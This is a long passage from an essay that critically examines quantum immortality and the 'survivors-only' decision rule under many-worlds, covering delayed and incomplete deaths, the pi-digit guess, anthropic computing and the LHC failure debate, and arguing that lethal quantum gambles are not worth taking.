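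A mortalist might instead judge agents by how often they achieve their goals. Immortalists who want to live would do badly, because they risk their lives for trivial gains. O'Brien replies that this test assumes they want to survive in all branches, when they may only want to survive in at least one. That is a fair reply, but the agent in the example fails by its own measure, since it can end up paying for locks that make all its surviving successors worse off.

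### Other ways to value a set of branches

The immortalist might reply that we need not decide by weighted sums. Price argues that many-worlds gives people something new to care about, the whole collection of branches: "Where goes ontology, there goes possible preference." Choosing the highest weighted sum is itself one way of ranking such collections, and he denies that rationality can require everyone to rank them that way.

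Price's main alternative treats successors as a group of people who deserve fair treatment. Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. No child is worse off under the unequal will, but many people would think it unjust. Price also imagines that he has lost a leg and surgeons offer him a copy of the other one. He then learns that they will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up without it. He no longer likes the offer, even when told that the copy will be in a branch of very low weight.

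Price says that if there is only one world, we can mostly ignore an unlikely victim because we are confident the victim will never exist. On many-worlds, the victim certainly exists, so he thinks we still need a reason why a branch's low weight should make the suffering in it less important. He suggests that people might refuse to let any successor's welfare fall below some minimum, or might accept having fewer successors if those successors are better off, as in quantum suicide.

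Wallace replies that utilities can often reflect a concern for fairness. Someone who dreads harming any successor can assign that harm a very large negative utility. But if she refuses every benefit that involves suffering on some branch, however small that branch's weight, she violates continuity. He thinks the physical case for continuity is very strong, because no real agent can control its acts with perfect precision.

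Price seriously challenges the theorem, but his challenge doesn't support the survivors-only rule much. An agent that follows this rule uses weights to compare the branches where it survives, so it also needs a reason why weight matters. A minimum standard for every successor would presumably forbid killing fifteen sixteenths of them. The suggestion about quality over quantity fits the rule, but an agent that applies it afresh at each choice will face the conflict that X, Y and Z produce.

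The physicist Kent is equally sceptical of the theorem. In one of the thought experiments in *One world versus many* (Kent 2009), advanced beings run simulated universes and replace each one with several successors whenever someone presses a button. They write a number in each successor, and the numbers follow the rules for weights. The inhabitants can't count the successors, so using these numbers may be their only workable way to divide their concern among them. Kent denies that this makes the numbers matter, because a policy can be the only convenient one available and still lack a justification.

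He also describes policies that don't use a weighted sum. One agent judges an act by how well things go at a chosen percentile of the weight. Suppose it uses the tenth percentile from the bottom and is offered money to accept a 0.01 percent risk of death each second. It would accept the offer for any single second, because it survives at the tenth percentile, but refuse it for a whole hour, because the deaths would add up to about 30 percent of the weight. If it decides one second at a time, it will end up accepting the risk for the whole hour.

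Kent concedes that such cases give some motivation for diachronic consistency, but he doesn't think rationality requires it. The percentile policy is well defined once someone fixes the period that each decision covers, and it works sensibly for decisions that are far apart. People's values also change all the time, partly because of their own earlier decisions. In Kent's example, someone can want their successors to include both a king and a beggar while knowing that the beggar would try to become a king. These are good reasons not to treat every conflict over time as irrational. The survivors-only agent is harder to excuse, because its values don't change, it doesn't want variety, and it reverses its preference only because it has stopped counting Z.

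Kent's "future self elitist" is a more interesting rival. This agent considers only its best-off successor, so it accepts any lethal gamble with a good enough prize unless its chance of survival is exactly zero. In the example it prefers Y both beforehand and afterwards, and never pays for a lock. But it violates the stricter part of diachronic consistency. If Z were worth 5, the agent wouldn't care beforehand whether its successor in the other half got 1 or 1.1, although that successor would care. It also violates continuity, since a slightly better life in a branch of tiny weight can outweigh everything else. Kent admits that the policy may be hard to follow, because the agent would have to search through branches of minute weight for the best outcome. But he points out that weighted sums have a similar problem. A branch of weight 10⁻²⁵ with a utility of −10³⁰ contributes −100,000 to the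 sum, enough to outweigh every ordinary gain and loss.

Kent also objects to the proof, arguing that branches and their weights aren't precisely defined, so no agent could have the complete ranking of acts that Wallace requires. Jansson, in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, objects to state supervenience. If the mind is physical, an agent's preferences depend on its physical state when it chooses, but it doesn't follow that they depend only on the states its acts will produce. Jansson thinks Wallace can't fill this gap without assuming something about probability, which he is trying to derive. These objections threaten the derivation of the Born rule, but they do little to help the survivors-only agent. That agent has already accepted the weights, and its two plans have values of 0.5 and 0.011, a difference far too large for imprecise weights to explain.

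### Reckless but consistent agents

The table shows how several agents would value the choice between X and Y, and the plans they could make beforehand.

| Rule | X | Y | Planning on X | Planning on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors-only | 1 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.011 |
| Death-as-zero | 1 | 0.011 | 0.5 | 0.0055 |
| All-branches, death at −10 | 1 | −9.89 | 0.5 | −4.94 |
| All-branches, death at 1 | 1 | 1.001 | 0.5 | 0.5005 |
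| Kent's elitist | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

The survivors-only agent is the only one that changes its mind. The agent that gives death a utility of 1 considers death as good as the life in X, so it accepts a 99 percent risk of death for a small improvement. It still satisfies independence, and the Deutsch–Wallace theorem gives it no reason to be more careful.

Consistency therefore doesn't require an agent to value its life. If an agent does prefer life to death, the theorem is a strong but disputable argument for counting every death branch at its full weight. Independence alone is an argument against the survivors-only rule, whatever the agent thinks of death. Someone can discount her death without conflicting with independence by giving it a higher utility and keeping its weight in the sum, but many-worlds then gives her no extra reason to play.

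## Instant death, complete death and quantum chance

An agent might shrug off the conflict over X, Y and Z and follow the survivors-only rule anyway. The rule still wouldn't recommend many real dangers, because it rewards a gamble only if the losers disappear from the count, and most ways of dying don't remove them cleanly. The note that Bruce reprints, which Tegmark posted on his website after popular articles had brought him a lot of letters, gives three conditions for a successful experiment:

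1. The random event must be quantum, so that the experimenter really ends up both alive and dead.
2. The device must kill the experimenter, or at least make him unconscious, before he can become aware of the result.
3. The device must be virtually certain to kill him and not just injure him.

Tegmark added that most accidents and common causes of death clearly don't meet all three.

### Death after a delay

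In his 1997 paper, Tegmark puts the time limit at about a hundredth of a second, his estimate of the timescale of human perception. With a longer delay, the losing branch contains someone who knows he is about to die, which Tegmark admits spoils the effect.

Keeping the loser ignorant of the result doesn't solve the problem. Bruce imagines a lottery player who avoids hearing the result and whose device will kill her a few minutes after the draw if she has lost. Nearly all the people in her position have already lost, so she is almost certainly about to die, although other versions of her will be rich. Bruce writes that he would be terrified in her place.

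Sebens and Carroll (2014), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, call the time after the branches have separated and before the experimenter registers the result the "post-measurement pre-observation" period. Sebens thinks any delay before death rules out certainty of survival, and he illustrates this with a story about prisoners. Someone divides into 100 copies, who go to sleep in numbered prison cells. During the night, 99 of them, chosen at random, die. One copy is certain to wake up, but the copy in cell 27 has only a 1 percent chance of being that one. Shortening the time between the copying and the deaths doesn't improve her odds.

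Even a device that met Tegmark's limit would leave some delay before death. Sebens quotes a rough estimate that decoherence takes about 10⁻²³ seconds for a gram of matter in two positions a centimetre apart, so the branches would separate long before a hundredth of a second had passed. The loser wouldn't notice the result, but she would briefly be alive in a branch of her own.

An immortalist can reply that a loser who exists so briefly never has an experience, so nobody could find herself being that loser. Turchin estimates that the shortest period of experience is a few tens of milliseconds, which is longer than Tegmark's limit. For delays that short, I think the two sides are about even, because the dispute depends on whether a person must exist long enough to have an experience before she can be wrong about her prospects. The immortalist can't give this reply for delays of seconds or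 minutes.

The players in Szegedy's game are asleep, so someone might argue that they have no experiences after the result either. But then a sleeping player counts as a possible future self only if she is going to wake up. The same rule would apply to a patient whose doctors freeze her and might revive her later. An immortalist should tell her to expect to be frozen and then wake if they are going to revive her, but to expect the freezing to fail if they never will. What she should expect tonight would then depend on what the doctors decide in fifty years, which is strange for a rule about the next experience.

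### Choosing when to count the survivors

A puzzle from a LessWrong discussion shows that delay also makes the survivors-only rule ambiguous. At 8:00, a quantum coin determines whether a slow lethal process begins. If the process begins, the player notices within minutes and is dead by 8:15. If it doesn't, she leaves unharmed at 8:15.

At 7:59 she gives a probability of one half to being in the middle of the lethal process at 8:03, because she will still be alive in both branches then. She is also certain that she will walk away unharmed at 8:15, because by then she will be alive only in the safe branch. These expectations are inconsistent, because nobody who is in the process at 8:03 walks away at 8:15.

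In the survivors-only rule, S is 1 at 8:03 and 1/2 at 8:15, so the rule gives different answers depending on when the player counts her survivors. Suppose a freak event saves her in one billionth of the losing weight. If she counts only once, at 8:15, her chance of being one of these lucky losers is about one in a billion. If she rescales at every moment, she has an even chance of entering the process and is then certain to be rescued from it, so the chance is one half.

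Counting only once, at the end, leaves out the last minutes of a player who is awake and frightened before she dies. If she rescales at every moment, she should expect that ordeal half the time, which makes the gamble far less attractive. She could also accept an even chance that her experience will end, but then she agrees with the mortalist.

### Deaths that leave no time

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* answers the delay argument with an example from physics. Physicists have known since at least the 1970s that empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If it isn't, a random quantum fluctuation could create a bubble of the lower state, a process called vacuum decay. The bubble would expand at the speed of light and almost certainly destroy all life in its path. No signal can travel faster than light, so nobody could see it coming.

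Whether this removes the delay depends on how branching spreads. If branching spreads no faster than light, it reaches a person at the same moment as the bubble, so she is never alive on a doomed branch. If branching happens everywhere at once, a bubble that formed five billion light-years away has already put her on a doomed branch, and the delay is longer than the age of the Earth. O'Brien considers both views plausible but uses the first to get a case without delay. He argues that any sound objection to quantum immortality should also work in that case.

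Vacuum decay is a good answer to the claim that delay refutes quantum immortality in every case, but a gambler can't trigger it at will. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025) reports that 11 of 20 experts put the likelihood of even arbitrarily advanced technology causing it at zero.

### Incomplete deaths

A device that sometimes fails to kill is a more practical problem. Let p be the weight of the winning branches, and let f be the fraction of the losing weight in which the device injures the player instead of killing her. The winners then have weight p, the injured losers have weight (1 − p)f, and the survivors-only rule drops everyone else. The share of the surviving weight in which the player is an injured loser is

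(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose the player wins in one two-millionth of the weight, and the device fails in one millionth of the losing weight. If we divide the total weight into two million equal parts, she wins in one part, loses but survives injured in about two, and dies in the rest. She is therefore injured in about two thirds of the weight in which she survives. The LessWrong post that introduced these figures put the chance of injury at one in three, but that is the chance that a surviving player has won.

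Under the all-branches rule, a failure rate of one in a million barely affects the value of the gamble. The survivors-only rule divides by S, which is about 1.5 millionths here, so each failure counts nearly 670,000 times as much. This division makes a tiny chance of winning look like a certainty, but it also increases the weight of every other outcome that the person survives.

Bruce considers a lottery with a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and a device that fails 1 percent of the time. The odds are about a million to one that a survivor is poor and injured instead of rich and unharmed. For rich survivors to be a hundred times as likely as injured ones, the failure rate would have to be below one in ten billion. Bruce doubts that any comparable machine has ever been that reliable, let alone a new design that nobody has fully tested.

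The table applies the survivors-only rule to these cases and to the sixteen-player game. The utilities are 10 for ordinary life and 11 for life with the prize, as before, and 5 for life with a severe injury.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Failure rate | Injured share of survivors | Value of playing | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen-player game | 1 in 16 | 1 in 100 | 13% | 10.2 | 10 |
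| LessWrong example | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1 million | 67% | 7.0 | 10 |
| Bruce's lottery | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | 99.9999% | 5.0 | 10 |

Even the sixteen-player game is only just worth playing under the rule, and a failure rate above 1 in 75 would make declining better. For the LessWrong example, the threshold is about 1 in 10 million. The gambles that seem to gain most from dropping the death branches have the longest odds, and even very rare failures make these not worth taking.

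The player also can't estimate f from the device alone. In the losing branches, she could survive because of a power cut, a wiring fault, an interruption by a stranger or something nobody has thought of. Anyone relying on a one in two million chance has to consider every other event that is about as likely.

### Endless decline

Ordinary causes of death usually act slowly and often fail to kill. Turchin points out that a slower process of dying makes a person more likely to survive injured and suffering. He expects anyone who attempted suicide because of quantum immortality to end up seriously injured, and he considers quantum immortality one of the strongest arguments against suicide.

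David Lewis's fear of endless decline comes from applying the same reasoning to a whole life. If a person had three accidents like the one he described, each with a 10 percent chance of escaping unharmed, her chance of being unharmed after all three would be 1 in 1,000. The decline doesn't depend on those exact numbers, because barely escaping death is usually much more likely than escaping it unharmed.

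Bruce reports that Deutsch, asked about the prospect at a seminar, said it didn't frighten him. Deutsch expects that in the vast majority of branches where he lives for a very long time, medical advances will have kept him alive and in reasonable health. Bruce agrees that an unlikely medical breakthrough is far more probable than an endless run of molecular accidents that keeps a failing brain alive, but he objects that medicine already keeps many people alive after their lives have stopped being worth living. He also finds no comfort in healthy branches elsewhere when he thinks about the moment after a serious accident, because all his successors from then on start with the injury.

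Tegmark replies that consciousness can fade gradually. A person can't experience a branch where she is absent, but she can experience one where she thinks more slowly and remembers less. Wallace similarly argues that consciousness presumably depends on a large group of neurons, so a smaller group can continue in a branch where the rest have stopped working, and then a smaller group still, until practically nothing is left.

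These replies make Lewis's prospect less frightening, but they also weaken the survivors-only rule, which requires a sharp line between branches with a successor and branches without one. If people usually lose consciousness gradually as they approach death, anyone applying the rule has to decide how much a barely conscious successor counts. Counting her fully leaves Lewis's problem in place, while counting successors less as their consciousness fades lets a person's expectation of further experience shrink to nothing, which is close to the ordinary view of death.

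### Dangers that are the same in every branch

Bruce doubts that Tegmark's requirement of quantum chance excludes much, because chaotic processes quickly turn tiny quantum differences into large ones. Many lotteries, for example, draw numbered balls from a tumbling cylinder, and a tiny change in the position of an electron on the other side of the world soon changes where the balls are. An ordinary lottery draw can therefore have different results in different branches.

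Bruce is right about many future events, but people are also uncertain about things that are already settled or could never have varied. Suppose an experimenter thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that an unknown law of physics makes her experiment fatal. If the law exists, it holds in every branch, and only a freak interruption could save her in any of them. If it doesn't exist, she is safe in practically all of them. Her 1 in 10 therefore reflects her ignorance of the law, not the fraction of branches in which she dies.

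The survivors-only rule goes badly wrong if she treats this ignorance as branch weight. Let c be her credence that the law exists, and let V be the value of the experiment if it is safe. If she drops the fatal possibility and rescales the remaining 1 − c to 1, she values the experiment at V however large c is. She then ignores every unknown danger that would kill her completely. The argument for expecting only survival doesn't justify this rescaling, because it depends on her having a successor somewhere, and a fatal law may leave her with none.

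She therefore has to apply the rule to each possibility separately and weigh the results by her credence. With credence 1 − c she gets V, and with credence c she has no successors, so the rule gives no value. If she assigns that second case Szegedy's large negative utility, even a small c can be enough to stop her. If freak events leave her a few successors, the rule does give a value, but that value depends on the lives those events leave her, and it counts with the full probability c.

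Treating ignorance correctly also changes the figures for unreliable devices. The 1 percent in Bruce's lottery has to be the fraction of losing branches in which the device fails. Suppose instead that the player has 1 percent credence in a design flaw that would injure every loser, and is sure that the device works perfectly if it lacks that flaw. Her chance of being injured is only about 1 percent, because dividing by S magnifies only the failures that vary between branches. This is lower than the chance Bruce calculates, but a design flaw could also make the device kill the winners, and then no branch would contain a survivor.

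### Guessing a digit of pi

The economist James Miller devised a case that combines ignorance with quantum chance, which Miller and Turchin discuss at length in *Quantum Immortality*. Before going to sleep, a player who doesn't know the tenth digit of pi guesses it. During the night, a machine flips seven quantum coins. The player survives if the guess is right or if all seven coins land heads, and otherwise dies while asleep.

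The guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. The total probability of survival is

1/10 + 9/10 × 1/128 ≈ 0.107

By ordinary Bayesian reasoning, someone who wakes up should be about 93 percent confident (0.1/0.107) that the guess was right. But an immortalist is already certain that he will wake up. If he knows in advance what he will conclude, it seems that he should be 93 percent confident of his guess before he goes to sleep. He could do the same with any other digit, so he could apparently learn mathematics by threatening his own life.

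Miller answers that the coins and the guess must be treated differently. The coins land differently in different branches, so some successor is sure to see seven heads. The guess is already made and pi has the same digits everywhere, so the guess is either right or wrong in every branch. If it is wrong, the player dies in branches with 127/128 of the total weight, and the survivors all guessed wrong and saw seven heads. An immortalist should therefore remain 90 percent confident that his guess is wrong, and expect to survive because of the coins.

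This prevents the absurd prediction, but it creates a problem after he wakes up. Imagine 1,000 players, each guessing a separate unknown digit. About 100 guess right and keep their full weight. The other 900 each keep 1/128 of theirs, which adds up to the weight of about seven players. So about 93 percent of the surviving weight belongs to people who guessed right, and survivors who bet nine to one that they had guessed wrong would mostly lose. Turchin traces the conflict to two views of identity. If people follow a continuous path through the branches, a player who guessed wrong will certainly survive through the coins. If we compare all the survivors at the end, most of them guessed right.

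Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that someone who believes both in quantum immortality and in a high risk that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity has to reject simple Bayesian reasoning about survival or go beyond it. If the danger is real, such a person needs luck, which can vary between branches. But whether the danger is real may, like the digit of pi, be the same in every branch. In their joint article, Turchin also takes seriously the idea that favourable events today could be early signs of guaranteed survival. I see no support for this in many-worlds, since future deaths don't change the present weights of branches.

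A mortalist doesn't have to choose between the two answers. She is 10 percent confident of her guess before going to sleep and 93 percent confident if she wakes up. She gave herself only an 11 percent chance of surviving, so survival is good evidence for her that the guess was right. But surviving doesn't make it so, and if she was wrong, she is dead in nearly all of her branches.

The result changes if a quantum device chooses the guess, because different branches then contain different guesses. The right guess is in a tenth of the total weight, but in about 93 percent of the surviving weight. Proposals to search for an answer by destroying the branches with wrong guesses rely on the guesses differing between branches.

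## Experiments that use death to select results

An agent that follows the survivors-only rule can use destruction to select correct answers. It has a quantum device pick an answer at random, checks the answer, and destroys itself, or the whole world, if the answer is wrong. Because it counts only the branches where it has a successor, it expects to get the right answer at the first attempt, however improbable that is. The method applies to any problem where checking an answer is easier than finding one, such as guessing the combination of a lock.

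### Sorting a list by destruction

The standard example is a joke about a sorting method that shuffles a list, checks whether it is in order, and destroys the world if it isn't. A commenter makes the joke under *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?* (Yudkowsky 2008), a LessWrong post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, to mock people who think the method would really work.

Ten different items can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and only one is sorted. If the device gives each order the same weight, the branches with a sorted list have a total weight of about 0.00000028. If the device also works perfectly, the survivors-only rule rescales this weight to 1, so the method appears never to fail.

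Now suppose the device fails to destroy anything in one millionth of the losing weight. As with the injured lottery players, these failures join the survivors. The share of the surviving weight with an unsorted list is

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.00000028) ≈ 0.78

So about 78 percent of the survivors have an unsorted list. Reducing this to below 1 percent would require a failure rate under about one in 360 million. With twenty items and the original failure rate, only about one survivor in 2.4 trillion has a sorted list.

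The method isn't faster than ordinary sorting. A fair shuffle of ten items needs about 22 random bits to pick one of 3.6 million orders, and the best ordinary method sorts them with at most 22 comparisons. For longer lists, both numbers grow at about the same rate. A commenter who noticed how many random bits the shuffle needs added that real programs use fewer because their generators can't produce most of the possible orders. Such a generator also gives the same order in every branch where it starts the same way. If that order is wrong, nobody survives in any of those branches.

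Another commenter worried about bugs in the code that shuffles or checks the list. Someone replied that only the versions of you who happened to avoid the mistake would survive. That is true of mistakes that kill, but destruction selects for anything that prevents it, including a mistake that makes the program accept every list. Suppose programmers make this mistake in branches with one ten-thousandth of the total weight. Those branches all survive, while the branches with a correct program keep only 0.00000028 of their weight. About 99.7 percent of the survivors then have the faulty program, and almost none of them have a sorted list.

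### Computing with postselection

Computer scientists have studied an idealised version of this trick. Postselection means keeping only the runs of an experiment that gave a chosen result. Physicists do this routinely, but if the chosen result has probability p, they need 1/p runs on average to get it once, so sorting ten items by random shuffling takes about 3.6 million shuffles. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked what a quantum computer could do if it could postselect on any result with a probability above zero, however small, without repeating runs.

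In *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* (2005), Aaronson proved that such a computer could efficiently solve exactly the problems in a class called PP. A typical PP problem is to decide whether a logical formula with n yes-or-no variables is true for more than half of their 2ⁿ possible settings. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ settings, far too many to check one by one. PP includes the better-known class NP, which contains the yes-or-no problems where a proof that the answer is yes can be checked quickly.

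Aaronson calls the destructive version "anthropic computing". It can be applied to an NP problem, such as whether any setting of a formula's 20 variables makes the formula true. A quantum device picks one of the roughly one million settings, and you survive only if that setting works. If no setting works, you would die in every branch, so the procedure needs an exit. In branches with a total weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, the device skips the test and you live. If the formula has a solution, the branches where you survive by finding one outweigh the exit branches by at least about a million to one. If it has none, you survive only in the exit branches. So if you find yourself in an exit branch, you can be almost sure that there is no solution.

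The exit requires a much more reliable device. If the device failed one time in a million, those who survived because it failed would outweigh those who took the exit by about a million to one. These survivors would have a setting that doesn't work, which would tell them almost nothing about the other settings.

Aaronson's theorem doesn't show that any of this is possible. To compare classes of problems, he assumed a resource that quantum mechanics doesn't supply, and he used it to give a short proof of a known fact about PP. Dividing by S is a step in an agent's calculation and doesn't change the weights of the branches. If a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, random guessing would take about 10³⁰ tries to find it. An agent that destroyed itself in every branch where its guess was wrong would need one try, but would keep only about 10⁻³⁰ of its weight.

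### The broken collider

In September 2008 people began to discuss the same idea in connection with the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine that smashes protons together. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had just switched it on, and a few people feared that the collisions would destroy the Earth. When a serious fault stopped the machine within days, others joked that this was the anthropic principle at work. Observers can find themselves only where conditions allow observers, so if a working collider were fatal, the only branches with anyone left would be those where it broke down. The Oxford University blog Practical Ethics traces the idea to Moravec, who suggested in *Mind Children* (1988) that repeated failures of an accelerator might be a sign that a working one destroys the world.

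The real cause was a failed splice between two magnets, according to Physics Today's *Did design flaws doom the LHC?* (2010). Lucio Rossi, who oversaw the production of the magnets, blamed poor design and a lack of quality control.

Yudkowsky thought the joke was premature, because the collider wouldn't have produced any collisions by then anyway. But he used it to ask how many failures it would take before you considered the anthropic explanation. He also asked whether, after 100 failures in a row, you would keep the collider powered up but try to fire it only after something like nuclear terrorism or a global economic crash. Under the survivors-only rule, this policy looks excellent, because it would remove most of the branches where your successors live with such disasters.

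The blogger Scott Alexander, commenting as Yvain, answered the second question with ten representative branches. In his example, CERN promises to fire a lethal collider one week after any major terrorist attack. Nine branches have no attack, and the tenth has one on 1 January 2009. On 2 January the people in the nine branches are happy, while those in the tenth are distraught about the attack and know they have only days to live. On 8 January CERN fires the collider and everyone in the tenth branch dies. The people in the other nine are no better off than they would have been without the policy, because their branches were never going to have an attack.

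Alexander later noticed that he had treated the branches as separate before they split, but he thought the general point still held. He was right, because nothing that happens in a losing branch can improve a winning one. If an attack happens in one of ten branches, and life has a utility of 10 without an attack and 6 after one, the average without the policy is 9.6. With the policy, the survivors' average rises to 10, although no survivor gains anything. If death counts as zero, the total across all ten branches falls from 96 to 90.

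Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, compared the policy to killing yourself when someone steps on your foot, to lower your subjective probability of having your feet stepped on. Someone else suggested that the policy might help because nobody would dare to attack under a threat of global annihilation. That benefit would come from deterring terrorists, which works equally well in a single world. The threat wouldn't deter an attacker who wants everyone dead, and it can't prevent an economic crash.

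The policy also needs a collider that works. One commenter pointed out that after 100 failures, the obvious prediction is that the next attempt will fail too. The scheme is reliable only if a breakdown is much less likely than the disaster not happening. This may be easy for a single rare disaster, but the post on Practical Ethics describes linking the collider to a news feed, so that it starts whenever the stock market falls, terrorists strike or someone gets sick. Practically no branch would be free of all these events, so nearly all the survivors would be alive only because the collider had broken down. A reader of the blog adds that many surviving branches would be ones where nobody had developed the technology, or where everyone clever enough to run it had happened to die, so they needn't be paradises.

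### Whether failures show that the machine is lethal

Z. M. Davis, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, answered the first question with a calculation that started with odds of a billion to one against the collider being lethal. Anyone still alive to look would almost certainly see a lethal collider fail, while Davis assumed that a harmless one would fail on each attempt with probability 1/5 because the equipment is so delicate. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of danger by 5. Twelve failures multiply them by about 244 million and thirteen by about 1.2 billion, so after thirteen failures the collider is more likely to be lethal than not. A similar calculation in the Practical Ethics post gives 30 failures, about what Davis's method gives if a harmless collider fails half the time.

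Even if we accept this way of counting, the calculation leaves out other explanations. James Miller pointed out that a design flaw might stop the collider from ever working, and other commenters suggested sabotage. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a flaw or sabotage makes every attempt fail. Each new failure is as likely under this hypothesis as under the lethal one, so a flaw or sabotage remains 100,000 times as likely as a lethal collider, whether there have been thirteen failures or a thousand.

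The physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proposed a stranger rival explanation, that an influence from the future might prevent colliders from producing large numbers of Higgs particles. The Practical Ethics post describes a test in which CERN agrees to abandon the collider if eleven dice all land on one, a chance of about 1 in 363 million. That result would be evidence for the theory. If the theory were true, the collider would seem just as cursed, but nobody would have died in any branch.

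A commenter called steven also objected that survivors of a lethal technology should mostly have escaped it in the likeliest way, usually by living in branches where people never built the collider. Surviving through a run of 100 failures would be very unusual. If each attempt fails with probability 1/5, such a run has a weight of about one in 10⁷⁰.

The most basic objection came from a commenter called simon, who argued that the failures are no evidence of danger. Whether a machine breaks down doesn't normally depend on what it would have done if it had worked. Whether a collider is lethal or harmless, the branches where it fails thirteen times in a row have about one part in 1.2 billion of the total weight. If we apply Bayes' theorem to these equal weights, the odds stay at a billion to one. Davis instead compared the share of survivors who see a failure at each attempt, which is 100 percent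 for a lethal collider and 20 percent for a harmless one.

Yudkowsky defended the comparison of survivors, although he admitted that he knew the approach was wrong and had nothing better. It assumes that mere survival tells you nothing about whether the collider is lethal, and simon found an awkward consequence of this. Write L for "a working collider is lethal" and A for "humanity is alive afterwards". The assumption is that

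P(L | A) = P(L)

By Bayes' theorem, it follows that

P(A | L) = P(A)

On these probabilities, a lethal collider does not make humanity any less likely to be alive afterwards. So if someone takes the failures as a warning of danger, the same assumptions give them no reason to care about that danger.

One reply was that the probabilities we use to predict experience needn't be the ones we use to make choices. Suppose you get a cookie whichever way a coin lands, but on tails you also split into two copies, and each gets one. You can be certain of a cookie and still think tails is twice as good. Likewise, you can be certain of surviving and still care how much weight the branches where you die carry. The economist Robin Hanson took this position in the comments. He was willing to use Bayes' theorem to judge whether the failures came from a selection effect, but he wouldn't want to kill most versions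 of himself. This is a good reply, but followers of the survivors-only rule can't use it, because under their rule the weight of those branches doesn't count when they make choices.

Mallah instead measures evidence by the share of all conscious life, past and future, that observes a result. A lethal collider would remove nearly all of the future but none of the past. If the future would otherwise contain as much conscious life as the past, this cuts the total roughly in half, so the people who see thirteen failures make up about twice as large a share of it. In that case, thirteen failures only double the odds that the collider is lethal, whereas Davis multiplies them by more than a billion. The factor would be larger if the lost future contained more conscious life than the past.

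### The parallel with fine-tuning

A person who already knows that a machine is lethal might make a different inference and take her survival as evidence for many-worlds. Papineau rejects this inference because the person knows that she herself survived, not just that somebody did. In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien compares this with a dispute about the constants of physics. Almost any significant change to these constants would apparently make life impossible. Some philosophers explain why they permit life by supposing that there are very many universes with different constants. A few of these universes are then bound to permit life, and we could only have found ourselves in one of those.

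The philosopher Roger White objected in 2000 that we know something more specific: that *this* universe permits life, which the existence of other universes doesn't make any more likely. O'Brien argues that White and Papineau reason in the same way, so either both arguments succeed or both fail. This is awkward for Papineau, Carroll and Wallace, who have all indicated that they find the many-universe explanation viable.

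One obvious difference between the two cases is that the experimenter was alive before the experiment and could ask how likely she was to survive it, whereas nobody was alive before the constants took their values. O'Brien replies that White's defenders also treat the universe's existence as already known when they ask whether it permits life.

That reply may show that White's argument is no worse than Papineau's, but it doesn't make the difference irrelevant. A mortalist gives herself the same chance of surviving whether many-worlds or collapse is true, so her survival isn't evidence for either theory over the other. O'Brien suggests that many mortalists may prefer to accept survival as evidence for many-worlds while denying that they should expect to survive. It is hard to see how they could do both, because the odds they gave in advance determine what they should conclude afterwards.

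Mallah's objection to the survivor's inference depends on bystanders. He can still accept the many-universe explanation, because without suitable constants there would be no observers at all. A machine that destroys a whole planet falls between these two cases. It leaves nobody on Earth to observe the failure, but people lived there before the accident, and there may be observers elsewhere.

### Reactors with a perfect record

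O'Brien's story shows how a safety record can mislead when only survivors can keep one. In the story, a new kind of fusion reactor supplies almost all of humanity's energy, but a theory that has passed every other test predicts that the reactors risk causing vacuum decay. Some people argue that the theory must contain a mistake, since the reactors have been running for more than twenty years, but nobody finds a better theory, and scientists eventually accept it.

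The mortalists all want to stop the reactors but can't agree on how. An immediate shutdown would lead to economic collapse, famine and war. A gradual shutdown seems inconsistent, since every extra hour almost certainly destroys the Earth and eventually everything that light from the Earth could reach. In the end nobody does anything, and the few who still worry get a reputation as fanatics.

The story depends on how people treat the evidence of those twenty years. Suppose that under the theory the world has an even chance of surviving any five minutes. Twenty years contain about 2.1 million such periods, so the total weight of the surviving branches is a decimal with more than 600,000 zeros before its first nonzero digit. A mortalist should treat survival as evidence against the theory. Even if she began with odds of a trillion to one in its favour, she should be down to even odds after 40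 periods, or three hours and twenty minutes. The mortalists in the story instead treat the evidence as an immortalist would, even though they reject the immortalist's view of the future.

Someone who counts only survivors learns nothing from the twenty years, because every survivor sees a perfect record whether the reactors are harmless or almost certain to destroy the world. A long record without accidents is normally some of the best evidence that a technology is safe, but an immortalist cannot use it to judge the risk of instant and total destruction.

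Lethal outcomes can also distort an experiment's results. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked what would happen if only some of a collider's collisions were lethal. The machine might seem to work perfectly, but no survivor would record a lethal collision. The physicists' data would be missing one type of event, and they might conclude that it was physically impossible.

Dangers that leave survivors are easier to learn about. In *All of Yvain2's Comments + Replies*, Alexander suggests that the near-misses of the nuclear age are a more convincing test case for the anthropic principle than a collider breakdown or two. He mentions officers such as Stanislav Petrov, whose unlikely decisions may have prevented a nuclear war. But a nuclear war might leave many people alive. If war happened in branches with 90 percent of the total weight, and a tenth of humanity survived it, nearly half of all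 survivors would be living after a war. A history without nuclear war is therefore some evidence about the risk, even for people who count only survivors.

Physicists have also looked for evidence beyond the Earth. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* reviews an earlier scare that RHIC, a collider at Brookhaven in the United States, might create a "killer strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would convert everything it touched. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space, so one group of physicists used the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years to estimate an upper limit on the danger, and another used the observed rate of exploding stars. The stars are especially useful evidence because astronomers would still be here to notice if strangelets were destroying stars.

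Vacuum decay leaves no such witnesses, but in 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to estimate how rare such natural catastrophes must be. If they were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so they inferred that such catastrophes happen less than about once in a billion years. This limit applies to the risk from a machine only if similar events already occur in nature, which may not be true of a new type of reactor.

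### People who never agreed to the experiment

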